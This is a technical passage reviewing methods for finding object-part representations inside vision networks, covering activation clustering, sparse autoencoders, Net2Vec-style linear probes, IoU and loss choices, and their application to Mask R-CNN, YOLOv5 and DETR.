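If a part corresponds to a pattern across many filters, examining one filter at a time is the wrong way to find it. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) looked for such patterns by clustering. They used VGG-16 trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so their results, like Network Dissection's, don't come from a detector.

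For each of six kinds of vehicle, they collected activation-map pixels from many photographs. Each activation-map pixel in pool4, the layer they mainly used, has 512 values. They scaled each list of values to length 1 and grouped similar lists using an algorithm called k-means, without any part labels. K-means alternates between assigning each list to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its lists. After merging similar clusters, they had 176 to 257 for each kind of vehicle.

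Scaling each list to length 1 removes the strength of the response and keeps only its direction. The squared distance between two scaled lists is 2(1 − cosine similarity), so the clusters group activation-map pixels whose responses point in similar directions. Wang and colleagues found this step critical and suggest that the direction of the response carries the visual information.

To use a cluster as a part detector, they marked positions whose values were close to the cluster's centre. They compared the best cluster for each labelled keypoint, such as a headlight, with the best single filter. They also trained a linear classifier on the same layer with the keypoint labels, to estimate how well a method with labels could do. The mean AP for each vehicle was:

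| Vehicle | Best filter | Best cluster | Classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 38 | 45 | 58 |
| Motorbike | 35 | 45 | 56 |
| Bus | 42 | 49 | 68 |
| Bicycle | 40 | 50 | 57 |
| Train | 25 | 30 | 49 |
| Aeroplane | 26 | 30 | 53 |

The filters had more chances to score well by luck, since the best one was picked from 512 filters but only about half as many clusters. Even with only 64 clusters for cars, the best cluster had a mean AP of 40, slightly above the best filter. The clusters' advantage was bigger on a larger set of part labels that covered most of each vehicle, where they scored 53 against the filters' 36 for cars and 39 against 23 for trains.

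The classifier trained with labels did still better for every vehicle, so the layer contained information about parts that the clusters did not isolate. This was partly because clusters and parts do not match one to one. A single cluster could cover both the side and front windows of a car, and several clusters could cover different regions of one part. Some clusters matched the sky behind aeroplanes or the railway tracks under trains. Many were also specific to one viewpoint, such as the front or the side.

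These scores also depend on a loose definition of a match, which allowed a detection to be up to 56 pixels from the labelled point. A follow-up, *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), gave each part a box of 100 by 100 pixels and required an IoU of at least 0.5. If the detected box is shifted only horizontally or vertically, its centre can then be at most 33 pixels from the centre of the labelled box. On this test, the best clusters for car parts had a mean AP of 28, even when the size of the car was known. Across all six vehicles the mean was 31, compared with 40 for a classifier trained with labels.

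Combining clusters worked much better. Wang and colleagues let 45 clusters vote for each part, and used labelled examples to learn where each cluster tends to respond relative to the part. This raised the mean AP to 60. But a cluster for wheels could vote for a car's window, so the high score doesn't mean the layer represents the window itself that precisely.

### Sparse autoencoders

K-means assigns each position in an activation map to exactly one cluster, but a position on a car's tyre might be "wheel", "black" and "close to the ground" at once. A sparse autoencoder can describe that position as a combination of several features. Researchers train this small network on the outputs of one layer, without labels, while the main network stays fixed.

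A sparse autoencoder has two steps. The encoder turns the layer's output x into a list of feature values z, most of which are zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

z = σ(W_encᵀ(x − b))
x̂ = W_decᵀz + b

Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to reduce the difference between x and its reconstruction x̂. The function σ sets most of the values to zero, for example by keeping only the 32 largest. Because only a few features can be active at once, each has to be useful by itself for some kind of input.

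Features usually outnumber channels. For the 256 channels at P2, a sparse autoencoder might have 2,048 features, each with its own direction in the 256-dimensional space. The output at the tyre could then be 3 times the "wheel" direction plus 1 times the "black" direction. Researchers hope this separates meanings that share a filter, such as the wheels, legs and paws in AlexNet.

Researchers first developed the method for language models. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is one of several works that extend it to vision transformers, a newer type of image network. The features have no names, and training doesn't force them to match human concepts. One concept may be split between several features, a general feature may have gaps that more specialised ones fill, and two concepts that often appear together may share one feature.

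### Tests against annotations and random baselines

Early evidence relied heavily on the images that activate a feature most. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a feature by how similar its strongly activating images are to one another. It also reports that different features rarely share top images, with only 20 of about 75 million pairs sharing more than half of their combined top images. But a feature may not match any concept a person would name, even if its top images look alike and differ from those of other features.

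*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) instead compared features with human labels. The study used two general-purpose image models, CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. The labels came from COCO and from a collection of bird photographs with attributes such as a striped belly. The study treated each feature as on or off for an image and measured its agreement with each label by the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). If 60 images show a striped belly and a feature is on for 40 images, 30 of which show one, precision is 30/40 = 0.75, recall is 30/60 = 0.5 and F1 is 0.6.

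A feature could match the label "striped belly" because it responds to the kind of tree striped birds tend to sit in, rather than to the stripes. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image-editing model to make pairs of photographs that differ in one attribute or object, such as the same bird with a plain and a striped belly. A feature that represents the stripes should activate only on the striped version.

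Trained sparse autoencoders did clearly better than untrained ones on both tests, and the untrained ones scored nearly zero on the edited pairs. The earlier score based on the similarity of top images, when averaged over all features, barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones or from random activations. That score was designed for single features, not whole autoencoders, but the result still weakens claims based on it.

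Allowing up to three features per concept improved the match, as expected if concepts are split across features, but every type of sparse autoencoder still scored well below a linear probe trained with labels on the same outputs. Klotz and colleagues conclude that individual features recover only part of the models' information about attributes.

Adding features to an autoencoder did not reliably help. Untrained autoencoders also matched labels better as they grew, because there were more features to choose from, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted this baseline. After the correction, larger autoencoders often still matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edited images. For one common type, tested on birds with CLIP, the match with labels improved up to 2,048 features, while the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. A moderate size gave the best balance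 between the two measures.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares trained and random versions on CLIP, by inspecting images that activate rarely active features. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer meaning than random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous. The benefit of training therefore seems to vary between layers, although this visual comparison is less systematic than the one with annotations.

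None of these evaluations tests whether a feature can locate a part. Their labels apply to whole images, so a feature for "striped belly" could score well without locating the belly. *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026) also uses whole-image categories, including objects, scenes, foods and facial expressions.

Little or no published work appears to apply sparse autoencoders to object detectors, and the results for CLIP and DINOv2 may not carry over to Mask R-CNN. A simple, direct test would be to train a sparse autoencoder on the activation-map pixels at P2, scale each feature's map up to the image size, and compute its IoU with the arm masks. The test would also need an untrained autoencoder of the same size as a baseline, because the best of 2,048 random features will overlap with some arms by chance.

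## How a linear probe locates a part

In the experiments on clusters and sparse autoencoders, a linear model trained with labels did better than the best single filter, cluster or feature. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) uses such a model to locate concepts. The model learns a weight for each filter in a layer, then uses the weighted sum to mark the concept's pixels.

### From an activation map to a mask

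In the form that Schwalbe later applied to Mask R-CNN, the method has six steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that training the probe cannot change it.
2. Run a photograph through the network and take the activation map of one layer.
3. At each position, compute the linear probe's total, using weights w and an offset b. This is called a 1×1 convolution, because each total depends on a single position and the weights are the same everywhere.
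4. Enlarge the grid of totals to the size of the concept mask, using bilinear interpolation to blend neighbouring values.
5. Apply the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any total into a value between 0 and 1.
6. Mark every pixel whose value is above 0.5.

Ignoring the enlargement step, the probe computes p = σ(w·a + b) for each activation-map pixel a. Since σ(0) = 0.5, thresholding p at 0.5 marks exactly those pixels where w·a + b is above zero, so the sigmoid doesn't affect the final mask. Training needs the sigmoid because a yes-or-no output usually stays the same when the weights change slightly, which gives no indication of whether the change helped.

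Suppose a layer has three channels and the probe has w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. For four activation-map pixels, the first and last of which belong to the part, it gives:

| Channel values | Total | After sigmoid | Marked | Belongs to part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.73 | Yes | Yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | −2 | 0.12 | No | No |
| (1, 1, 2) | 1 | 0.73 | Yes | No |
| (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | 0.38 | No | Yes |

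The predicted and true masks share one pixel and together cover three, so the IoU is 1/3. Because the second channel has a negative weight, a high value there counts as evidence against the part. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' filter groups could not use evidence against a part, because they only pooled boxes.

Fong and Vedaldi's original version differs in two ways. It reduces each channel to on or off, using Network Dissection's threshold, which only 0.5 per cent of a filter's values exceed, and its locating probe has no offset. Without an offset, a position where every channel is off gets a total of 0, so turning on a single channel with a slightly positive weight is enough to mark it. A negative offset raises the total weight needed to mark a position.

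### Set IoU and small parts

For a collection of photographs with predicted masks M and concept masks L, set IoU is

set IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

where both sums run over all the photographs. Suppose a probe's mask for a close-up arm shares 900 pixels with the concept mask, out of 1,000 that either covers. In a second photograph, it misses a distant arm of 50 pixels completely. The set IoU is 900/1,050 = 0.86, although the average of the two separate IoUs is only 0.45. When Fong and Vedaldi scored images separately, they found that the best single filter had an IoU of 0 on many of them, often because none of its values reached the threshold.

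A probe that marks every pixel gets a set IoU equal to s, the part's share of the pixels, because the intersection is the whole part and the union is the whole image. A probe that marks a random fraction q of the pixels has an expected score of about qs/(q + s − qs), which is highest when q = 1, so random guessing does no better on average. The part's share is therefore a natural baseline for any reported IoU.

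Schwalbe reports that the original Net2Vec averaged less than 0.05 on object parts, and that all-white masks can score just as high. Those scores are therefore poor evidence that the probes located parts. Schwalbe later obtained much better scores by training the probes differently.

Coarse layers make it even harder to score well on small parts. The wrist dot for the 180-pixel pedestrian is 4.5 pixels wide and covers about 16 pixels. At P5, where neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart, a probe that marks one grid cell covers 1,024 pixels. Even if the dot lies entirely inside that cell, the IoU is only 16/1,024, or about 0.016. The cell would be about 30 centimetres across on a person 1.7 metres tall, so the probe would score close to zero despite finding roughly the right place.

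Set IoU can also overstate how well a probe locates a part. Fong and Vedaldi computed it only on images that contain the concept, so a probe that marked arms all over a photograph of an empty street would not score any lower.

### Two training losses

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the probe's output is and that falls as the weights improve. Fong and Vedaldi used weighted cross-entropy. (Their printed formula omits the logarithms that define cross-entropy.) In its standard form, the loss for one image is

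−[α Σ log p + (1 − α) Σ log(1 − p)]

The first sum runs over the part's pixels and the second over the rest. The weight α is 1 minus the part's average share of the pixels. For arms that cover 4 per cent of the pixels, α is 0.96, so missing an arm pixel adds 24 times as much to the loss as an equally confident false alarm. Without the weights, a probe could get a low loss by predicting "no arm" nearly everywhere.

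However, this weighting encourages the probe to mark too much. Consider all the activation-map pixels with a certain pattern of values, and suppose a fraction r of them belong to the part. The loss for this group is lowest when

p = (1 − s)r / [(1 − s)r + s(1 − r)]

where s is again the part's share. This is above 0.5 whenever r is greater than s. If arms cover 4 per cent of the pixels, the ideal probe under this loss marks a pixel that has only a 5 per cent chance of being an arm. For a large object the effect is mild, but for a small part it can produce a mask several times too large.

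The Dice loss comes closer to measuring overlap directly. Let m be 1 for pixels in the part and 0 elsewhere:

Dice loss = 1 − 2Σmp / (Σm + Σp)

In the four-pixel example, the values at the two part pixels add up to 0.73 + 0.38 = 1.11, and all four values add up to 1.96. The loss is 1 − (2 × 1.11)/(2 + 1.96), or about 0.44. For yes-or-no masks, the Dice score (1 minus the loss) equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so any change that raises the Dice score also raises IoU, and vice versa. Background pixels correctly left unmarked don't affect the score.

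When an image doesn't contain the part, the formula's numerator is 0, so the loss is 1 however many pixels the probe marks. Training on that image therefore does nothing to discourage false alarms. Schwalbe preferred the Dice loss in 2021, but Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, went back to weighted cross-entropy because they considered the Dice loss less stable.

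### Combinations compared with single filters

Fong and Vedaldi mainly tested AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 682 Broden concepts that have pixel masks. For each concept, they chose the best single filter on one set of images and compared it with the weighted combination of filters on another set. The combination did at least as well for 91.6 per cent of the concepts in the first layer and 75.7 per cent in the fifth. Across the networks trained with labels, including VGG16 and GoogLeNet, combining filters improved performance by a factor of about two to four. For versions of AlexNet trained without human labels, the factor was five to six.

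A single filter did better than the probe mostly on concepts that were rare or small. The rare ones had only 10 to 100 training images, so the probe overfitted. The small ones covered less than 1 per cent of the image on average, as many object parts do, and Fong and Vedaldi found that training on them was unstable, particularly in later layers with coarse grids.

Fong and Vedaldi also trained probes on only the most heavily weighted filters of the fifth layer. For parts, performance peaked at 8 of the 256 filters and then fell, while for whole objects it peaked at 16. A probe could ignore the extra filters by setting their weights to zero, so adding them cannot have removed information. They suggest that training is more likely to settle on a poor solution when there are more weights to learn. A low score for a part may therefore reflect a badly trained probe rather than a missing representation.

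Concepts also shared filters. One fifth-layer filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and about 15 per cent of first-layer filters were each the best single filter for at least 20 concepts. A weighted combination can use such a filter for several concepts and use other filters to tell them apart.

Because each concept now had a vector, Fong and Vedaldi could do arithmetic with concepts. When they subtracted the vector for "torso" from the one for "person", the result was closest to "foot" and "hand", with cosine similarities of only 0.12 and 0.10. This is weak evidence that the network represents a person as a sum of parts, because the match could easily be a coincidence. Among 682 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, the one closest to a given vector would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.19.

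### Why the probe is linear

Schwalbe and colleagues restrict the probe to a linear model because the photograph itself contains the information needed to locate arms, and a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to extract it. They point out that such a probe could find arms even in the output of a network that simply copies its input, and we would then have to conclude that this network represents arms.

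Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, describe the same problem in terms of information theory. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so it cannot add information about what is in the photograph, but it can make that information easier for a simple model to extract. They tested this on ResNet-50, the same design as Mask R-CNN's backbone, with linear probes that predicted ImageNet categories. The error rate was 99 per cent for a probe on the raw image and 31 per cent for one after the last block.

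That comparison exaggerates the improvement. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over all positions, so the first probe received three numbers (the average red, green and blue) while the last received 2,048. But the number of channels cannot explain the whole trend, because the error also fell from 77 to 51 per cent across six blocks that all have 1,024 channels.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a method related to probing, used for matching a language model's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. When they lifted the restriction to linear mappings and allowed sufficiently flexible non-linear ones, they got a perfect match even for networks with random weights, which could not do the task.

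Linear probes can also succeed by memorising labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training a probe on random labels as well as real ones. On a language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy, but it also reached 71.2 per cent on random labels that it could only have memorised. The difference between the two scores, here 26 points, is called selectivity. Belinkov notes in a review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that linear probes tend to have higher selectivity than non-linear ones.

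A probe for arms at P2 can memorise little of its training data, because it has only 257 parameters and each 400-by-400 photograph supplies 10,000 activation-map pixels (although neighbouring ones are similar). A more serious concern is that even random layers can make information easier to extract. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers cut the probes' error from 8 to 2 per cent. To show that training made arms easier to find, a researcher would need to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the detector.

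Some researchers reject the preference for simple probes. Belinkov describes an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a layer contains. This is correct for total information, but that measurement is of little use for studying object parts, because a layer with a fine enough grid may retain most of what was in the photograph. A linear probe tests only whether a single weighted sum can separate arm from background. The filters in the next layer also start from weighted sums, so the network can readily use information in this form, although it may not do so.

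A linear probe can miss a part that the layer represents non-linearly. Suppose an arm is present when exactly one of two channels is on. To mark the two arm patterns, the probe would need w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which together require w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. To leave the other two patterns unmarked, it would need b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which together require w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights and bias can satisfy both, although a small non-linear probe would solve the problem. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies with strong evidence that networks do encode some concepts non-linearly. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a consensus that failure shows only that a linear model could not read the property at the chosen layer.

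### Probes that label whole images

A linear probe can take the whole activation map as input instead of one position at a time. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, which trains a linear classifier in this way to distinguish images that show a concept, such as stripes, from random images. The classifier's weights become the concept vector, which TCAV uses to test how sensitive the network's output is to the concept. About 30 images from a search engine were enough for some of the experiments, with no hand-drawn masks.

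The classifier gives one answer per image, so it can detect an arm in a photograph but not locate it. It is also much larger than a Net2Vec probe because it has a separate weight for every channel at every position. At P2, that would be 2.56 million weights instead of 256. With so many weights and so few images, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new images is informative.

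A classifier with separate weights for each position can also tie the concept to a place in the picture. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained such classifiers on images where the concept appeared only in certain regions, such as the left or right half. The largest weights were in roughly the same regions, so a vector labelled "red" could mean "red on the left". Legs are usually in the lower part of a photograph, so a TCAV classifier for "leg" could easily have this problem. A Net2Vec probe uses the same weights at every position, so it cannot learn a separate rule for each region.

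Whole-image labels have a further drawback for object parts, because a part and its object usually appear together. If nearly every photograph with an arm also shows a person, a classifier can label the images almost perfectly by detecting people. Fong and Vedaldi's results are consistent with this. When they also trained whole-image probes, using the average of each channel over all positions, the concepts closest to "dog" were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). With the probes that mark pixels, the closest were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73).

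But pixel labels don't guarantee that a probe separates a part from its object. Even with the pixel-marking probes, the vector for "wheel" was closest to the one for "bicycle", with a similarity of 0.86. Tests of a wheel probe should therefore also check that it leaves the rest of the bicycle, such as the frame and saddle, unmarked.

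## What had to change for large networks

Net2Vec's preparation steps were too computationally demanding for large activation maps, and its probes located parts poorly even in small networks. Schwalbe had to solve both problems before probing Mask R-CNN. Transformer detectors, which were studied later, posed another difficulty because they process an image as a list instead of a grid.

### Storing the activation maps

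Training the probe uses each photograph's activation map on every pass through the data. The detector is frozen, so the map is the same each time, and it is faster to run the detector once per photograph and store the result. Schwalbe stored the maps as 2-byte numbers, half the usual size, in a format that rounds each value by at most about 0.4 per cent.

The maps still take up a lot of space. For photographs of 400 by 400 pixels (224 by 224 for AlexNet), the sizes are:

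| Layer output | Grid | Channels | One image | 50,000 images | Cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet stage 1 | 100 × 100 | 256 | 5.12 MB | 256 GB | No |
| ResNet stage 2 | 50 × 50 | 512 | 2.56 MB | 128 GB | Yes |
| ResNet stage 3 | 25 × 25 | 1,024 | 1.28 MB | 64 GB | Yes |
| ResNet stage 4 | 13 × 13 | 2,048 | 0.69 MB | 35 GB | Yes |
| P2 | 100 × 100 | 256 | 5.12 MB | 256 GB | No |
| P3 | 50 × 50 | 256 | 1.28 MB | 64 GB | No |
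| P4 | 25 × 25 | 256 | 0.32 MB | 16 GB | Yes |
| P5 | 13 × 13 | 256 | 0.09 MB | 4 GB | Yes |
| AlexNet, last convolution | 13 × 13 | 256 | 0.09 MB | 4 GB | Yes |

One P2 map takes as much space as 59 AlexNet maps. Doubling the width and height of the photographs would quadruple every figure in the table. Schwalbe describes the uncached layers as the first backbone layer and pyramid blocks 0 and 1, which are presumably P2 and P3. Size alone does not explain why P3 was not cached, since ResNet's second stage is twice as large and is not listed as uncached.

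For an uncached layer, the detector has to process every photograph again on each pass, which also limited the checks Schwalbe ran. On the cached layers, Schwalbe used five-fold cross-validation, which trains five probes, each on a different four-fifths of the data. The five scores were almost identical, so the choice of training photographs made little difference. Schwalbe doesn't report this check for the uncached layers, which include P2, the pyramid's finest level.

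Keeping only some of the activation-map pixels would save memory. Each pixel takes 512 bytes at P2, so 20 from each of 50,000 photographs would need about 0.5 GB instead of 256 GB. Schwalbe's 2022 thesis describes a similar step for a small traffic-sign network, though it was done to balance the two classes, not to save memory. The probe first trained on equal numbers of positions with and without a given digit, which gave 91 per cent accuracy and improved the later results with every loss tested. A probe trained on such a balanced sample would mark too many pixels as belonging to a rare part, so a researcher would have to correct its offset afterwards on complete photographs.

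### Dropping the activation threshold

Net2Vec uses a preparation step from Network Dissection that keeps only the highest 0.5 per cent of each filter's values. Schwalbe's 2021 paper describes this step as infeasible for large networks because finding the threshold for that 0.5 per cent requires holding the activation maps of the whole dataset in memory at once. The thesis makes the weaker claim that finding the exact threshold requires all the maps of one filter at once. For one filter at P2, 50,000 photographs give 500 million values, which take up 1 GB and fit in an ordinary computer's memory.

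Two simple methods would find the exact thresholds for all 256 filters in a single pass:

- **Keep only the highest values.** The top 0.5 per cent of 500 million is 2.5 million values, or 5 MB per filter. For all the filters, that is 1.28 GB.
- **Count how often each value occurs.** A 2-byte number can take only 65,536 different values. With a 4-byte counter for each, all the filters together need 67 MB.

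Schwalbe's thesis mentions approximating the threshold by grouping values into bins or by using a subset of the photographs. The second method described earlier is a form of binning that is exact for numbers stored in 2 bytes. A streaming calculation would therefore have solved the memory problem, but it would still have needed an extra pass through the data before training.

A better reason to drop the threshold is that it would leave an average of only 1.28 of the 256 values at each position in the P2 activation map. If the channels were independent, 28 per cent of positions would have no values left, and a linear probe would have to produce the same output for all of them.

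Schwalbe tested skipping the threshold on AlexNet's five convolutional layers and VGG16's last two, using the five body parts in Broden. The scores changed by less than 0.01 per cent. However, these probes still used Net2Vec's original training settings, which gave part scores no better than those of an all-white mask. If two probes both mark nearly everything, they will score the same whether or not the threshold removes useful information. Schwalbe ran all the later comparisons without the threshold, so they show that a probe can work well without it, but not whether a well-trained probe would do better or worse with it.

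### Training settings for object parts

Net2Vec's loss also needed the part's average share of the pixels across the whole dataset. Calculating this average takes little memory, because a program can keep a running total, but Schwalbe objected that it adds a step and requires representative data in advance. One alternative is to calculate the share for each batch, the small group of photographs that the probe processes before each weight update.

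Weights computed for each batch vary more. A missed arm pixel is weighted 24 times as heavily as a false alarm in a batch where arms cover 4 per cent of the pixels, and 99 times as heavily where they cover 1 per cent. In a batch with no arms, false alarms would have a weight of zero and the probe would learn nothing from it. The other replacement is the Dice loss, which needs no weights.

The low part scores required further changes. Schwalbe compared several settings on AlexNet and VGG16:

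| Setting | Net2Vec | Alternatives tested | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Batch size | 64 | 8 and 128 | 8 |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, global weights | Cross-entropy, batch-wise weights; Dice | Dice |

The optimiser is the rule for updating the probe's weights. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The weight for a rarely active channel usually has a small gradient, so it barely changes. Adam divides each step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights for weak and strong channels change at similar rates. Schwalbe considered this suitable for activation maps because most of their values are small.

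With Adam, each step usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate. For example, with 10,000 training photographs, Net2Vec's batch size of 64 gives 157 steps per pass, so at its learning rate of 0.0001 a weight could move by only about 0.016 in one pass. The new settings give 1,250 steps per pass, and a weight could move by about 1.25, 80 times as far. Net2Vec's probes may therefore have failed on parts largely because they had hardly begun to learn.

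The new settings did much better than the original ones for all five parts on AlexNet, and the results on VGG16 were similar. Training converged quickly, so Schwalbe stopped after at most five passes. The improvement is good evidence that the earlier low scores came from the training procedure, not from a lack of information in the layers.

The comparison is weaker evidence that each change was necessary. Schwalbe chose the optimiser first, then the learning rate and batch size, and finally the loss. The higher learning rates were tested only with Adam, so gradient descent might also have worked with larger steps. The comparison also covered only the two small classifiers, and Schwalbe then applied the chosen settings to Mask R-CNN.

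### The cut-off for marking a pixel

Schwalbe's thesis also reports probes trained with unweighted cross-entropy. These probes learn probabilities close to the true frequencies. If a pattern of channel values belongs to an arm 30 per cent of the time, the ideal output is 0.3. A cut-off of 0.5 would leave every pixel with that pattern unmarked, even though marking them might raise the IoU.

The best cut-off follows from the definition of IoU. Suppose a mask currently has an IoU of J, and we consider adding a pixel that belongs to the part with probability p. On average, this increases the intersection by p. It increases the union by only 1 − p, because the union already contains every pixel of the part. The addition therefore helps if

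p/(1 − p) > J, or p > J/(1 + J)

For arms in Mask R-CNN, the best IoU in the thesis is 0.330, so the formula gives a cut-off of 0.25. Schwalbe found 0.26 by trying different values on validation images. For eyes, the formula gives 0.30 and Schwalbe's search gave 0.32.

Lowering the cut-off raised the score from 0.254 to 0.330 for arms and from 0.132 to 0.210 for ankles, but only from 0.424 to 0.436 for eyes. The detector and the concept vectors stayed the same, so scores from studies with different cut-offs are not directly comparable. Cross-entropy did slightly better than the Dice loss with a tuned cut-off, but worse at the standard cut-off of 0.5. The Dice loss also gave outputs that were less reliable as probabilities.

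### Averaging several probes

Two training runs for the same part can produce noticeably different concept vectors, even when their masks score about the same. Averaging the vectors makes the result more stable, but a plain average gives longer vectors more influence. Multiplying a probe's weights and offset by 10 leaves its mask unchanged but gives its vector ten times as much influence on the average.

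Schwalbe therefore scales each vector to length 1 before averaging. The plain average of (3, 4) and (40, 30) is (21.5, 17), which points mostly in the direction of the longer vector. After scaling, the vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their average is (0.7, 0.7), halfway between them. In an earlier study that the thesis includes, the averaged probe scored at least as well as the individual probes on average.

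### Choosing layers and branches

A detector has too many layers to probe them all. For Mask R-CNN, Schwalbe used the output of each ResNet stage and each pyramid level. For AlexNet and VGG16, she used the last convolutional output before each reduction in resolution except the first. In their 2025 study, Schwalbe and colleagues justify using the outputs of whole blocks on the grounds that information about a concept usually improves gradually over several layers, so a few evenly spaced outputs should come close to the best one.

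In a detector with parallel branches, however, a later layer is not always a further stage of the same process. Mask R-CNN's pyramid levels, for example, are alternatives for objects of different sizes. Its assignment rule sends even a box that fills a 400-by-400 image to P4, because 4 + log₂(400/224) is 4.84, which rounds down to 4. At that image size, the category and mask heads never take features directly from P5. The region proposal network does use P5, and the finer levels receive information from the same coarse grid, but a good probe score at P5 would still be weak evidence about the features the heads use.

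YOLOv5, a smaller convolutional detector, has three output branches for different object sizes. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) probed eight of YOLOv5's blocks for whole objects such as cars and dogs. They trained a separate probe for each photograph and scored it on that same photograph. On COCO, the mean IoU was 0.69 at block 6, fell to 0.54 at block 9, and rose to 0.67 at blocks 12 and 16.

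Block 9 is the last block of the backbone and has the coarsest grid. Later blocks also receive information directly from earlier, finer ones, so they don't depend on block 9 alone. In a preliminary test on 950 photographs, the probe for block 9 had a mean IoU of 0.55 but scored zero on 22 per cent of the photographs. Its average on the rest was about 0.71, as good as at any other block. The mean was low because of these complete failures, many of them probably on small objects. Someone who probed only the end of the backbone could easily have concluded that YOLOv5 represents these objects badly.

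Researchers usually follow one representative branch, but they have chosen different ones. Schwalbe and colleagues used block 23, which leads to the output for very large objects, as their late layer. Mikriukov and colleagues used block 20, on another branch, for their main comparisons. The mean IoU was 0.63 there, compared with 0.57 at block 23. A branch with a finer grid would suit small parts such as wrists better.

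### Turning a transformer's output back into a map

DETR, a detector from 2020, starts with the same type of ResNet-50 backbone as Mask R-CNN. It then reduces the 2,048 channels of the last ResNet stage to 256 and turns the grid into a list, with one 256-value entry for each position. The network's encoder processes this list in six layers. In each layer, every entry can take in information from every other entry, in proportions that depend on the image.

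The encoder keeps the entries in order, so Mikriukov and colleagues could rebuild the grid by cutting the list into rows. For a grid 13 positions wide, and counting from zero, entry 30 goes to row 2, column 4, because 30 = 2 × 13 + 4. The result has the same form as a convolutional activation map, so a linear probe can use it unchanged. Some transformers that classify images add an entry for the whole image, which Mikriukov and colleagues leave out because it has no position.

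This only works as far as the encoder. The decoder, which comes next in DETR, uses a fixed number of learned "object queries" that collect information from the whole image. Its output has one entry per query instead of one per position, so it cannot be rearranged into a spatial grid.

Even in the encoder, each entry corresponds only approximately to a place in the photograph. The entry at a wrist may contain information from anywhere in the image. Convolutional layers also mix in surrounding information, but only from within the receptive field. A probe that marks the right position in DETR therefore shows that the network stores something about the wrist there, but the evidence for it could come from a distant part of the image.

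Probes on DETR were also sensitive to their starting weights. When Mikriukov and colleagues started every weight at 1, 96.6 per cent of the probes in the fourth encoder layer had a final IoU of zero. When the weights started at 0, only 1.2 per cent failed, and the mean IoU rose from 0.02 to 0.68. Failures caused by a poor choice of starting weights could thus have been mistaken for strong evidence that the layer contained no information about the objects.

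The loss probably contributed to this. Mikriukov and colleagues kept Net2Vec's loss, which lacks the logarithms of true cross-entropy. Its gradient is proportional to σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), where z is the probe's total. This factor peaks at 0.25 when z = 0, where a probe with zero weights starts. At z = −5 it is only 0.007, so a probe that confidently misses part of an object receives almost no correction. With the logarithms, the corresponding value would be 0.993.

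The best layer in DETR depends on the kind of probe. Separate probes for each photograph had a mean IoU of 0.75 at the third of the four ResNet stages, 0.68 at the second encoder layer and 0.64 at the last encoder layer. A single probe for all photographs did better at the later layers, scoring 0.45, 0.56 and 0.59. The third ResNet stage has four times as many channels as the encoder, which makes it easier to fit a probe to one photograph. Finding weights that work across many photographs is harder, and the encoder seems to help with this. The single probe's score is more relevant for judging whether a detector has a general representation of arms.

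These later studies cover newer types of detector but not larger ones. DETR has 41.0 million parameters and the YOLOv5 version they used has 7.2 million, compared with Mask R-CNN's 44.4 million. The method should also work for open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever objects a user names in text, as long as the chosen layer preserves positions in the image. If the text influences that layer, its activation maps will change with the text. A researcher would then have to keep the text fixed, or test whether a probe trained with the text "person" still finds arms when the text is "car".

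### Comparing masks at a lower resolution

Training at full image resolution takes a lot of computing resources when a program first enlarges every channel. Schwalbe and colleagues instead scaled both the activation maps and the concept masks to 80 by 80 positions. Their images were 256 by 256 pixels, so this reduced the number of positions to compare by a factor of about 10.

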